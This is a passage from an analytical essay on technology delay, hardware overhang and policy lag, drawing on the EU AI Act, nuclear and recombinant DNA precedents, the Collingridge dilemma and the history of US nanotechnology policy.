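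Someone worried about overhang could accept all this and still oppose a pause, arguing that reaching a threshold would be dangerous at any time but more so with 16 times as many chips available. This argument works only if, without a pause, developers would reach the threshold while chips were scarce, and if people could do something useful with the extra time this scarcity allowed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that racing ahead doesn't remove the hardware overhang. Training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it, so when training finishes, the developer has enough chips to run many copies. A reader of AI Impacts gave the rough example that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 processors and could run it on about eight. On those numbers, the training hardware could run about 1,250 copies.

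The gap also widens as models grow. The same reader explained that a model three times larger takes three times as much computing power to run but about nine times as much to train, because developers also give a larger model more data. This is a strong objection to the claim that progress without a pause would involve no overhang, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that a pause would make the overhang larger.

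Finally, according to If Anyone Builds It, OpenAI head Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then tried to build far more computing hardware. Making more chips seems an odd response if the danger is having too many. A defender could answer that chips in constant use give developers steady feedback, and that only idle chips add to the overhang. But chips in use can be switched to other work, as the earlier example of outbidding showed. In any case, Altman's conduct is evidence about his motives, not about whether the argument is correct.

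Other critics of the overhang argument expect a pause to drive away money and staff, as a ban on any technology can, so that chip factories, data centres and research all fall behind. A shortage of AI chips in 2023 suggested that the industry had little spare capacity even without a pause. On this view, developers would face many shortages at once after a pause and would resolve them roughly as slowly as before.

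Opponents of a pause reply that people would keep buying chips to run existing models, and that chip makers plan their products years ahead. They also doubt that a halt of a few years would discourage many people from working in the field. They think the most realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs, so most research would continue. Both sides could be right about the pause they have in mind, which is close to the bottom row of the table for opponents and close to the top row for supporters.

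The critics add that the overhang argument tends to neglect the most obvious effect of a pause, which is delay. If developers would otherwise build dangerous AI in two years, an effective three-year pause postpones it by at least one year, however fast they work afterwards. If they would have needed ten years anyway, the pause no longer guarantees a delay, because it may replace some of the slow early years and make later progress faster.

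Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument about holding back a single technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He thought that if safety researchers avoided developing it, people would underestimate AI for longer and then see a more abrupt change when they found out what AI could do.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post from the AI company Conjecture, quotes this passage and disagrees. It argues that removing an overhang is the same as advancing AI capabilities, because somebody has to discover and publish what a model can do. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, was known to a small group of hobbyists for a few years before it spread. The post claims this delay slowed progress considerably. It also warns that small early advances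 compound into large ones.

If capability doubles every year, a discovery that doubles it brings every later milestone forward by one year, whether someone makes the discovery now or in five years. A later discovery adds more capability in absolute terms, but it saves the same amount of time. By the same reasoning, losing a year of progress delays later milestones by one year, not several.

In the discussion of the post, another participant guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring later developments forward by only about six months, because investment, chip production and staff training also take time. A one-year pause would then delay later developments by about six months, and faster progress would make up the other six. At the same ratio, faster progress after a three-year pause would make up a year and a half, which is between the table's results with and without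 research.

The same participant thought that faster progress had been helpful up to about GPT-3, in 2020, and harmful since. Time seemed more valuable closer to dangerous AI, because safety researchers would have better models to study. If a later year is worth twice as much as an earlier one, gaining six months later just makes up for losing a year now.

A researcher replied with preliminary, unpublished data on past technologies, in which a large advance had no visible effect on the percentage growth rate afterwards. Heninger's search for overhangs in other technologies supports this, since it found very few. If AI follows the same pattern, it would not catch up after a pause.

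## How long does policy take, and can it keep up with fast development?

Fast development is a problem for policymakers only if they are slower. Phoenix and Treder cited no precedent for their estimates of a decade or two. In the many past cases of making policy about a new danger, the lag ranged from a few weeks to a quarter of a century.

### What takes the time

To respond to a new technology, a government has to notice it, understand what it will do, agree on a response, pass a law, hire people to apply it, and start enforcing it. These steps can overlap, and some are much easier to speed up than others.

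Noticing new developments is among the easiest parts of policymaking to speed up, because a government can require people to report them. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders learn of progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can each develop AI at a restrained speed or race, and that learn what a rival is doing only after a lag. A longer lag lets a company race for longer before its rival finds out, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The paper concludes that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. The same disclosure would give earlier notice to regulators who would otherwise first hear about a model on launch day.

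Understanding a technology's effects takes longer. More staff and better tests help with questions that a laboratory can answer, such as whether a material is poisonous, but they help less with effects that appear only once many people use the technology. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which discusses robots run by general-purpose AI models, expects job statistics to miss much of the robots' effect on work, because they will take over tasks within jobs before they replace whole jobs. It proposes measuring how long information takes to reach institutions, how long institutions take to respond, and how long the people affected take to adjust. It doesn't yet have these measurements, and it acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about how widely companies use these robots.

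Nobody can reliably speed up political agreement, because money and staff don't reconcile rival interests, although a shared scare sometimes does. Once politicians agree, they can pass a law in days, but staffing a regulator takes longer. Regulators of an advanced technology have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies they regulate, and if those experts need years of training, as nuclear weapons designers do, a bigger budget can't produce them immediately. Enforcement also needs technical standards for inspectors to check against, and companies need time to meet them.

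### How long it has taken

The table shows several policies and the time each took from the event that prompted it.

| Policy | Prompting event | Rule or institution | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | First confirmed British cases, January 2020 | Law passed, March 2020 | 8 weeks |
| American civilian control of atomic energy | Bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | Atomic Energy Commission takes over, January 1947 | 1 year 5 months |
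| American guidelines on recombinant DNA | Call for a moratorium, July 1974 | Guidelines published, July 1976 | 2 years |
| Major American regulations | Agency first lists the planned rule | Final rule | 2.5 years on average |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Law in force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement powers begin, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
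| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties apply, December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | Treaty in force, March 1970 | 24 years 7 months |

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, recounts how the biologist Paul Berg planned work with tumour viruses and the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but put it off when colleagues feared it might create an infectious cancer. In 1973 scientists wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for a study of the risks. A second letter, in July 1974, called for a moratorium on the most worrying experiments. Researchers generally observed the moratorium until they met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to work out detailed rules.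 The National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of America's medical research, published its guidelines in 1976.

The guidelines came quickly partly because they needed no new law. They applied to research funded by the NIH, which could already attach conditions to its grants. The researchers affected had also asked for the rules. Many private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and the NIH relaxed them as experience showed that early fears were exaggerated. With a technology developed in secret, or by companies that expect to lose money from regulation, the government would have neither this control over funding nor the developers' support.

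The United States passed the Atomic Energy Act less than a year after Hiroshima, and a civilian commission took over the weapons programme five months later. The treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came into force 23 years after that, by which time the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs. Unlike the Act, which needed only Congress and the president to agree, the treaty had to satisfy countries that didn't trust one another.

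Treaties can be faster. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect in January 1989, less than four years after British scientists reported the ozone hole. But chemists had warned about these chemicals in 1974, and the lag is fourteen and a half years if counted from then. Every lag in the table depends on a similar choice of starting point.

The time taken by the EU AI Act can be measured from at least three starting points. The European Commission published a discussion paper on AI regulation in February 2020 and proposed the law in April 2021. The proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the law was still under negotiation, and legislators then added such duties. The Commission's powers to enforce them begin three years and eight months after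 ChatGPT's release.

Governments spent more than three years agreeing on the Act, and parts of it were then delayed. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, were due to start applying in August 2026. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready, so in July 2026 an amending law postponed the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

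Britain's Coronavirus Act shows how fast a legislature can work. Ministers introduced the bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. But officials had already drafted much of it for an influenza pandemic bill after a government exercise in 2016. The eight weeks in the table don't include that earlier work, and members of Parliament already agreed that the disease was dangerous.

If policymakers and developers both start today, the twenty-year project in the basic model takes six years, which is long enough for every policy in the table except the treaty and the duties on high-risk AI. If both start in five years, development takes 2.3 years, so the recombinant DNA guidelines would be ready about four months before it ends and the average major American regulation about two months after. If both start in ten years, development takes seven months, and only the emergency law would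 be ready in time.

Whether policy takes longer than development therefore depends on which policy is needed. If the danger is that many countries will build the technology, the answer is probably a treaty, which could take longer than even the six-year project. If the danger comes from a few laboratories that depend on public money, a funding agency may be able to act in time.

The table probably makes policy look faster than it is, because it includes only completed policies. It leaves out treaties that governments never agreed on, such as the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

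### The Collingridge dilemma

The drawback of starting early is that rule-makers know less. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

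In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but fuel stations, suburbs and jobs had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

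Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended decisions that let people discover mistakes quickly and cheaply and undo them at little cost. The Coronavirus Act partly fit this description, since most of its temporary powers expired after two years and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them.

Croy objected that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that a government has to know something about the likely mistakes to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out how much to spend monitoring it. He also thought that few technologies leave people as ignorant as the dilemma requires. Someone assessing electric cars in 1990 could predict far more than someone assessing petrol cars in 1908. On this view, policymakers usually know enough to start writing some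 rules and can add others as they learn more.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling say they think later writers have neglected Collingridge's other suggestions. One was to keep several technical options open so that society doesn't depend on one. Another was to favor systems made of many small units over those made of a few huge ones that need specialized, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling add that policymakers who know little about how a new technology will work can still avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions about other technologies.

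How much a government can learn before a technology exists depends on where the knowledge comes from. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, when using or scaling up a technology reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, when understanding improves because time passes. Collingridge's dilemma is most severe when nearly all the learning comes from doing. In the paper's economic model, the regulation with the best worst-case result is a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

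Fast development makes the dilemma worse because it leaves less time between the first clear evidence and the point where change becomes difficult. People took decades to build their lives around the car. Phoenix calculated that a nanofactory could copy itself in a day, and if so, thousands of people might have one within weeks. An AI company that publishes its model's weights can't withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded, so that decision is hard to correct from the first day.

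### Is law falling further behind?

Legal scholars call law's failure to keep up with technology the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which traces the term to Gary Marchant and others, describes the problem as structural, meaning that working harder within the same institutions would not fix it. When law lags behind, some new problems fall under rules written for older technology, and others under no rules.

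In The Bridge (2018), the bioethicist Wendell Wallach says that there "has always been a pacing problem" between technology and policy, but he and other scholars worry that technology has sped up. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a slow rule may be worse than late, because it can be based on conditions that no longer exist when it takes effect. EU legislators agreed on rules for general-purpose AI models in December 2023, but the rules could not be enforced until August 2026. If the computing power used to train frontier models grew fivefold a year over that period, as Epoch AI's trend implies, it rose about 70-fold.

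Evidence that rule-making itself has slowed is weaker. American agencies make most detailed regulations by publishing a draft, inviting comments and issuing a final version. Critics say that courts and presidents have added so many requirements that the process has "ossified". According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), the campaign group Public Citizen found that economically significant rules, roughly those with effects of at least $100 million a year, took about 2.5 years on average, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. Rules that began with an extra round of consultation averaged more than four years, though agencies may use that step mainly for rules that would be slow anyway.

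These figures show that major rules take years, but not that extra procedures are the cause. *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) analysed rule-making by all American federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedures systematically hampered them. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier study of 150 environmental rules, which found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and found that their agencies issue many rules despite similar constraints.

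*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to the Yackees from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, argues that they lack a standard for when rulemaking takes too long. It suggests using the deadlines Congress sets, which agencies rarely meet. This is a better test of whether rules come when legislators want them, although a legislature can set an unrealistic deadline.

The argument about delay depends little on who is right about procedures, because it only requires that development get faster while the policy lag stays the same. Even if rules have always taken 2.5 years, they can be too late for a technology that now develops in one year.

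In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses questions the image of a race between law and technology. She points out that many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no new law. When a technology does cause legal problems, she finds four kinds: it may need special rules, people may be unsure how existing rules apply to it, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or a rule may have lost its purpose. Courts and agencies can deal with some of these without a legislature. By 1858, for instance, American lawyers had two treatises on railway law, covering matters such as land rights and injuries to passengers.

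### When events outrun the people in charge

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Anders Sandberg (2018) calls the shortening of computing tasks "time compression". It causes trouble when some things speed up and others don't, such as when a process becomes faster than its supervisors. If a process and its controls both run ten times faster, the supervisors are no worse off.

Sandberg judges an organization by whether it can notice, understand and react to a challenge before the challenge changes. An empire, for example, loses control of a rebellious province if the province can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive. Empires dealt with this by letting local governors act on their own, and modern organizations give their lower levels the power to respond quickly. For a dangerous technology, this could mean letting an on-site inspector stop an experiment without waiting for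 a minister's approval.

Reacting slowly can also make things worse. Someone steering a boat who reacts too late will turn too far, then too far the other way. A regulator working from old evidence can make the same mistake, tightening rules after a danger has passed or relaxing them as a new one appears.

The time available to react also limits how carefully people can think. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough time for a telephone call, but only five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. Faster computers don't solve this when people lack information, since nobody can sensibly decide how to respond before knowing whether the launch was real. Nor do they solve it for a new AI system if evidence about its effects takes months to arrive.

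Sandberg uses the philosopher James Moor's term "policy vacuum" for situations that demand action before anyone has a policy. He also draws on Bostrom's distinction between slow, medium and fast AI takeoffs. In a slow takeoff, society has time for considered decisions, and in a fast one, human decisions come too late to matter. In a medium takeoff, people have no time to work out a new response but can carry out one they prepared earlier. Sandberg calls such plans "cached", like data a computer stores for quick access.

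### What people can do without a new law

People who say fast development leaves "no time" for policy usually mean no time to pass a new law. A government may still be able to use its existing powers, and people outside government can respond on their own. The scientists who called for the 1974 moratorium got most of what they wanted two years before the NIH published its rules. A company can change a product's design in days, and a funder can stop paying for the work.

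Britain's first lockdown is a good example of using standing powers. Ministers imposed it under a public health law from 1984 rather than the new Coronavirus Act, and the regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, three days after the prime minister announced the lockdown. The disadvantage was weak scrutiny, because the House of Commons did not debate and approve the regulations until 4 May.

Powers like these work only if an earlier legislature anticipated the kind of problem, even if it didn't foresee the details. The 1984 law worked for a new virus because infectious diseases have much in common. A government could similarly give a regulator the power to halt any AI training run that failed a safety test, but it would have to know roughly which tests mattered. Broader powers cover more unexpected problems, but they are also easier to abuse.

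A rule can also specify in advance what will trigger it. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 per cent in a day, without anyone having to decide at the time. Sandberg points out that such a circuit breaker is only as good as its trigger, which may cause false alarms or miss real dangers. A trigger that misses some dangers can also make people feel safer than they are.

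The EU AI Act has a trigger of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Counting operations is easier than predicting what a model will be able to do. But an inefficient model may pass the threshold without being dangerous, and better algorithms let later models stay below it while matching the abilities of earlier models above it, as in the earlier example of Grok 4.

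A threshold for AI therefore needs regular revision. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* recommends testing revisable thresholds in particular industries first, and the EU Act lets the Commission change the Act's threshold without a new law. Revising a threshold still takes time, but it is much quicker than negotiating an Act.

If a policy depends on a trigger, somebody has to watch for the trigger and act on it, which is easier if the institution already exists. The NIH set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA in October 1974, before the Asilomar conference, and the committee first met the day after the conference ended. It could start turning the scientists' conclusions into guidelines without waiting for staff or an office.

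*Nanolessons for Revamping Government Oversight of Technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes merging six American agencies into a department with about 43,500 staff and a budget of roughly $18 billion a year. The department would forecast the effects of new technologies early enough to influence them, and manufacturers would have to assess the risks of each product before selling it. If a product already on sale came under suspicion, the department could halt its manufacture or distribution while it investigated.

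With that power, the department could act on later dangers without waiting for new legislation. Setting it up would still require an Act of Congress and a difficult merger, so it would help only if the government finished both before a fast technology arrived. The department would also regulate products one at a time. If each review took weeks, it could not keep up with a nanofactory owner who downloaded a new design every day.

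If development took seven months, a government could probably use an existing power, carry out a prepared plan or pass an emergency law in that time. It could not expect to negotiate something like the EU AI Act, and rivals could not conclude a treaty unless they had agreed on most of it beforehand.

### Could AI speed up policymaking?

Some governments hope that AI will shorten the policy lag. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates said it expected an AI system for drafting and reviewing laws to speed up lawmaking by 70 per cent. The following month the British government announced that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish public consultation into themes, which normally takes officials a long time. The 70 per cent figure is a forecast by a government promoting its own project, and sorting consultation responses is only one of many steps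 in making policy.

Policymakers also have to choose among a growing number of ideas. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* argues that traditional deliberation can't cope with the speed and complexity of AI, and it offers a way to assess policy proposals at scale. Such a method could help officials find the serious options sooner, but they would still have to persuade other people to accept one.

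Sandberg expected computers to help with the parts of government that process information or make formal, well-defined decisions, and to help less where officials need social or strategic judgement. He also mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps nobody can speed up limit how much faster a whole task can go.

The EU AI Act shows how severe that limit could be. After the proposal in April 2021, negotiators took nearly 32 months to reach a political agreement. Finishing the text, translating it, voting and publishing took nearly eight more, and another 24 passed before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If AI had eliminated the eight months between agreement and publication, the whole process would have been 12 per cent shorter. If it had also halved the negotiations, the process would still have taken about 40 months.

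The final 24 months might be easier to shorten. Companies and regulators used that time to prepare, and AI could draft technical standards, check documents and help a small staff examine more models. Officials would need to trust the results, particularly if they used a company's own model to check its work. Sandberg also warns that governments may come to favour the routines computers do well over slower ones that require judgement, and that people may not accept decisions they can't understand.

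Everyone else would have the same AI tools. Lobbyists could write more objections in less time, and AI companies could use their models to develop better ones. If AI made development five times faster and shortened policymaking by a third, policymakers would finish their work sooner but fall further behind development. They would benefit most from using AI on work they could finish in advance, such as drafting emergency rules and testing triggers against past cases.

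## Does delay leave policymakers more time or less?

In the basic model, a project that starts today takes 6.0 years, while one that starts in ten years takes 0.57. The ten-year delay moves the technology's arrival from 6.0 years from today to 10.6. Policymakers who can begin work today gain 4.6 years from the delay, but those who can begin only once the project starts lose 5.4 of their 6.0 years.

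| Delay (years) | Warning time if policy work begins today (years) | Warning time if it begins with the project (years) | Share of a three-year policy that has to come before the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | None |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.3 | None |
| 5 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 23% |
| 10 | 10.6 | 0.57 | 81% |
| 15 | 15.1 | 0.11 | 96% |

If a policy takes three years of work, only the last seven months can be done during a project that starts ten years late. Policymakers have to do the first two years and five months, about 81 per cent of the work, before it starts.

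Policymakers can start at any time in the next four years and seven months and still have more than the 6.0 years they would have had by starting today without the delay. For very slow policies, a delay may be the only way to finish in time. Phoenix thought an international administration might take more than a decade to set up. If it took exactly ten years and work began today, it would be ready four years after the technology without the delay, and almost seven months before it with the delay.

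Some governments react only when a project produces something striking. If they begin when the developers have done half the work, they have twenty months left without a delay and about three with a ten-year delay. But twenty months was already too short for most of the policies whose lags have been recorded. Delay therefore does the most damage to governments that act promptly once a project starts but never earlier.

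### Three reasons to want slower development

People may want a technology to come later for different reasons. The researcher Michael Aird separates three, which he calls ordering, gradualness and distance from now. In the supermarket example, ordering is whether the crossing is ready before the shop opens, gradualness is how long the builders take, and distance from now is how long it is until opening day.

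The order in which technologies arrive matters when a particular safeguard should come first. For example, someone might want companies to have good methods of screening customers' orders for dangerous DNA before cheap desktop DNA printers go on sale. If the screening will be ready in three years, it makes little difference whether the printers arrive in five years or fifty.

Gradual development gives people early signs of danger and more time to work once they can see what the technology will look like. A later arrival gives them time for many kinds of precaution, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But this extra time helps only if people are already working on the risks, or will start without early versions of the technology to prompt them. Aird adds that the world might also become safer for unrelated reasons, for example if countries learned to cooperate better.

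Phoenix worried mostly about gradualness, as do opponents of an AI pause who fear an overhang. Supporters of a pause tend to care more about the other two. They want safety methods or treaties to exist before the most dangerous systems do, and think more years make this more likely. The two sides could accept every number in the table and still disagree, because one focuses on the development time and the other on the arrival date.

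Aird thinks a later arrival date can be a sign of more gradual development. But he also gives hardware overhang as a case where a later date is a sign of less gradual development, as it always is in the basic model.

### Is time near the end worth more?

Opponents of a pause often argue that the most useful safety research needs AI systems similar to the dangerous ones. For example, researchers can learn more about whether an advanced model deceives its users by testing a similar model than by theorizing. On this view, a year of research shortly before dangerous systems arrive accomplishes as much as several earlier years, so a delay that adds early years at the expense of late ones is a bad trade.

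In the model, a ten-year delay adds ten years before the project starts and shortens development by 5.4 years. Policymakers who work throughout are worse off only if a year during development is worth more than about 1.85 years beforehand. For a two-year delay, the threshold is only 1.2. Short delays do worse because the first year of delay adds twelve months before the project starts but shortens development by about ten.

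These figures assume that policymakers use all of the early years. If they use only half of a ten-year delay, they have less working time than they would have had without the delay, even if early years are as valuable as late ones.

Nobody has measured how much more useful a year is to policymakers when it comes late in a technology's development, and it must vary with the task. Some safeguards take years to build, and work on them can start before the product is finished. When scientists began to worry that very small manufactured particles might be poisonous, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering asked the government for £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years. According to *Getting Nanotechnology Right the First Time*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this money would only pay for developing the methods and instruments that testers needed. If a regulator waited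 for the final product before starting such work, the testing tools would arrive ten years after the product.

Some negotiations may be easier early on. In his article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix suggested that the safest way to develop molecular manufacturing might be a single international programme. He thought a country with an established programme of its own would be less likely to join. He also thought widespread environmental monitoring was the best answer to many of the risks, but doubted that anyone could set it up quickly.

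A pause in AI development deprives researchers of valuable time only if developers afterwards rush through the stage when research is most useful. Suppose that stage is the last two years before powerful AI arrives. If a three-year pause begins just before those two years, and developers then recover more than two years of progress in their first large training run, they could skip most of the stage. If the same pause comes eight years before arrival, they skip earlier years instead, and the last two go on much as before. If sceptics of the overhang argument are right that developers could not catch up in months at any point, a pause would take little or no time from that final stage.

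### What governments did with early warning about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is a good test of whether governments use early warning, because campaigners warned about molecular manufacturing long before anyone had a serious programme to develop it. One of the most prominent warnings was *The Big Down*, published in January 2003 by the ETC Group, which had campaigned against genetically modified crops. It covered both molecular manufacturing and nanomaterials, which have structures so small that they behave in new ways. Nanomaterials were already in sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers.

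The group planned to use delay as time for policy. It wanted governments to stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials while they assessed the risks. Reason's *The Smaller the Better*, an article against the moratorium, quotes the group's stricter position on molecular manufacturing, which "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" until society understood it better. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that the group also proposed an international forum to evaluate new technologies.

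Phoenix's Center for Responsible Nanotechnology agreed that molecular manufacturing was dangerous but opposed the moratorium. In a statement carried by Nanotechnology Now, it predicted that a global shutdown would drive the research underground and could create an unstable black market.

U.S. federal spending on nanotechnology kept rising, from $270 million in 2000 to $960 million in 2004, according to Fisher and Mahajan's *Contradictory intent?* (2006). In December 2003 President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which authorized about $3.7 billion over four years. The Act told officials to speed up the use of nanotechnology in industry and to make sure that researchers considered its ethical, legal and environmental effects. Fisher and Mahajan thought these instructions conflicted.

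Congress nearly ordered a study of molecular manufacturing. An earlier House version of the bill referred to it unmistakably and used the word "self-replication", according to a US News report quoted in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. The final Act instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into a pattern, as they do when water freezes. Chemists already used self-assembly every day, so the new wording avoided the disputed question of whether machines could build things by placing molecules.

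The New Atlantis reports that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to get the original study removed. The group's head, Mark Modzelewski, said scientists had no interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". Phoenix objected in Nanotechnology Now (2003) that people needed to know what molecular manufacturing could do and when it might arrive, and that they could have learned this from the original study.

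The Act did order a second study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, on topics including self-replicating machines, their release into the environment and defences against them. It also listed AI "which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns that officials should consider, almost nineteen years before ChatGPT. Fisher and Mahajan thought this could be read as either a sensible precaution against an uncertain but very serious danger or an empty concession to public worries. They noted that a House committee had defeated a proposal to reserve at least 5 per cent of the money for research on social and ethical effects. On the amounts the Act authorized, that would have been about $46 million a year.

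The National Research Council committee studying self-assembly quickly found that it worked, then chose to examine molecular manufacturing as well. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the committee said it had trouble judging the idea because so few experiments had tested its main principles. It compared Drexler's work to a 1903 paper on space travel by the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, published 54 years before the first satellite. The committee recommended funding experiments that could link the theory to something researchers could demonstrate.

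In a later article, The New Atlantis reported that none of the federal nanotechnology money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the experiments the committee had recommended. The Act's funding authorizations ended in 2008. Members of Congress introduced bills to renew the Act in three later Congresses, but none had passed when the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) appeared.

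Most of the policy work on nanotechnology dealt with nanomaterials. Federal spending on their health and environmental risks rose from $8.5 million in 2004, less than 1 per cent of the nanotechnology budget, to $91.6 million in 2010, about 5 per cent. *Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso 2016) reviewed nearly 90 academic papers from 2003 to 2013 on governing nanotechnology. A common concern in the early papers was a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Later papers concentrated on the safety of nanoparticles and on adapting existing rules. Bosso concluded that major reform of American regulation was unlikely without a perceived crisis.

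### Neglect or sound judgement?

Policymakers had good reasons to put molecular manufacturing aside. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said self-replicating nanorobots were impossible, and Mihail Roco, who led the government's nanotechnology committee, dismissed them as science fiction. Drexler disagreed. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the best-known exchange between the two sides, which appeared in the same month as the Act. Meanwhile, companies were selling nanomaterials, and some early studies had found damage in animals. Bosso thinks familiar risks like these were the ones that mattered for policy, and that neither citizens nor political systems are good at planning for a distant future that may never come.

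Policymakers in 2003 couldn't have known that nobody would build an assembler by 2026, so we can't judge the decision by that fact alone. They had some guesses about timing, such as Phoenix's ten to thirty years. In 2006, the National Research Council calculated that chip makers might work at the scale of single atoms in about 40 years if their progress continued, though it warned that many unpredictable things could change this. Even ten years, Phoenix's shortest estimate, was more time than most policies need. Waiting to write detailed rules was therefore reasonable, except for an international agreement, which could easily take longer.

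Not finding out more is harder to defend. The committee had said that nobody could reliably predict what these systems would be able to do, which is different from saying they were far away. A few experiments could have shown whether the government could safely keep waiting, and they would have cost little compared with a programme worth about $1 billion a year. Limited money is therefore a weak excuse for not running them. Widespread doubt among chemists is a better one, because funders can't pay to test every idea that most specialists reject.

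This case supports Phoenix's fear that governments would not prepare before the start date, even though they could. Policymakers have had more than twenty years of warning about molecular manufacturing and have used very little of that time. But many didn't believe the warning. Governments sometimes prepare for dangers they recognize, as Britain did when it drafted a pandemic bill years before Covid-19. A delay is more likely to produce useful policy when experts broadly agree that the danger is real.

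### More people to regulate

Even policymakers who use a delay well may face a harder task afterwards. Suppose that the cost falls from $2 billion to $100 million in ten years, in line with Phoenix's estimates, and that the number of organizations able to pay rises in proportion, from five to 100. If each has a 99 per cent chance of obeying a ban in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them obey that year falls from 95 per cent to 37 per cent.

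An early start doesn't prevent this, because the tools keep getting cheaper anyway. If a project began today and finished in six years, a rival starting then would need about $330 million, and about 30 organizations could afford it. Four years later 100 could, with or without a delay. By waiting, policymakers lose the early period when only a few organizations could build the technology, which is when policymakers could most easily make and test rules. The loss matters less if the first developer shares its methods or somebody steals them, because that period would then be short even without a delay.

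AI could become cheaper much faster. If chips improve by 49 per cent a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about 89-fold in three years. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $11 million. A pause on only the largest training runs would do little to slow this decline. When the pause ended, many more companies could afford to train a model that only a few could have afforded when it began.

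However, fewer organizations will try to build a technology than can afford to, as Phoenix's failed forecast of many competing laboratories showed. Regulators can also watch suppliers instead of users if everyone needs equipment that only a few firms make, such as the advanced chips that AI developers need. Regulators might not have this option once molecular manufacturing worked. Phoenix warned that a nanofactory would be easy to hide and able to copy itself, so a buyer would need a supplier only once.

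## Which strategies follow: early development, delay or control of pace?

People who agree that a late start makes development faster still disagree about what to do. Some want work to begin soon, some want a halt that also stops the tools from improving, and others want an early start followed by a slow finish.

### Early development

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology favored developing molecular manufacturing as fast as was safe. Phoenix and Treder told Cascio that they took this view because they thought the technology was risky and saw irresponsible development as the only realistic alternative. They said responsible development would require developers and governments to prevent an arms race, keep any one country or company from monopolizing the technology, share its benefits widely, regulate its environmental effects worldwide and protect people from severe economic disruption.

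The two men also rejected what they called the strict form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might be dangerous. They preferred an active form, in which people choose the least risky plan available and count the risks of doing nothing.

Starting early makes development take longer, while working faster shortens it. In the basic model, a project that starts today takes 6.0 years, but 3.5 years with three times the effort and 7.8 years with half the effort. A crash programme with triple the effort would therefore give a government that reacts only when work begins about 40 per cent less warning time.

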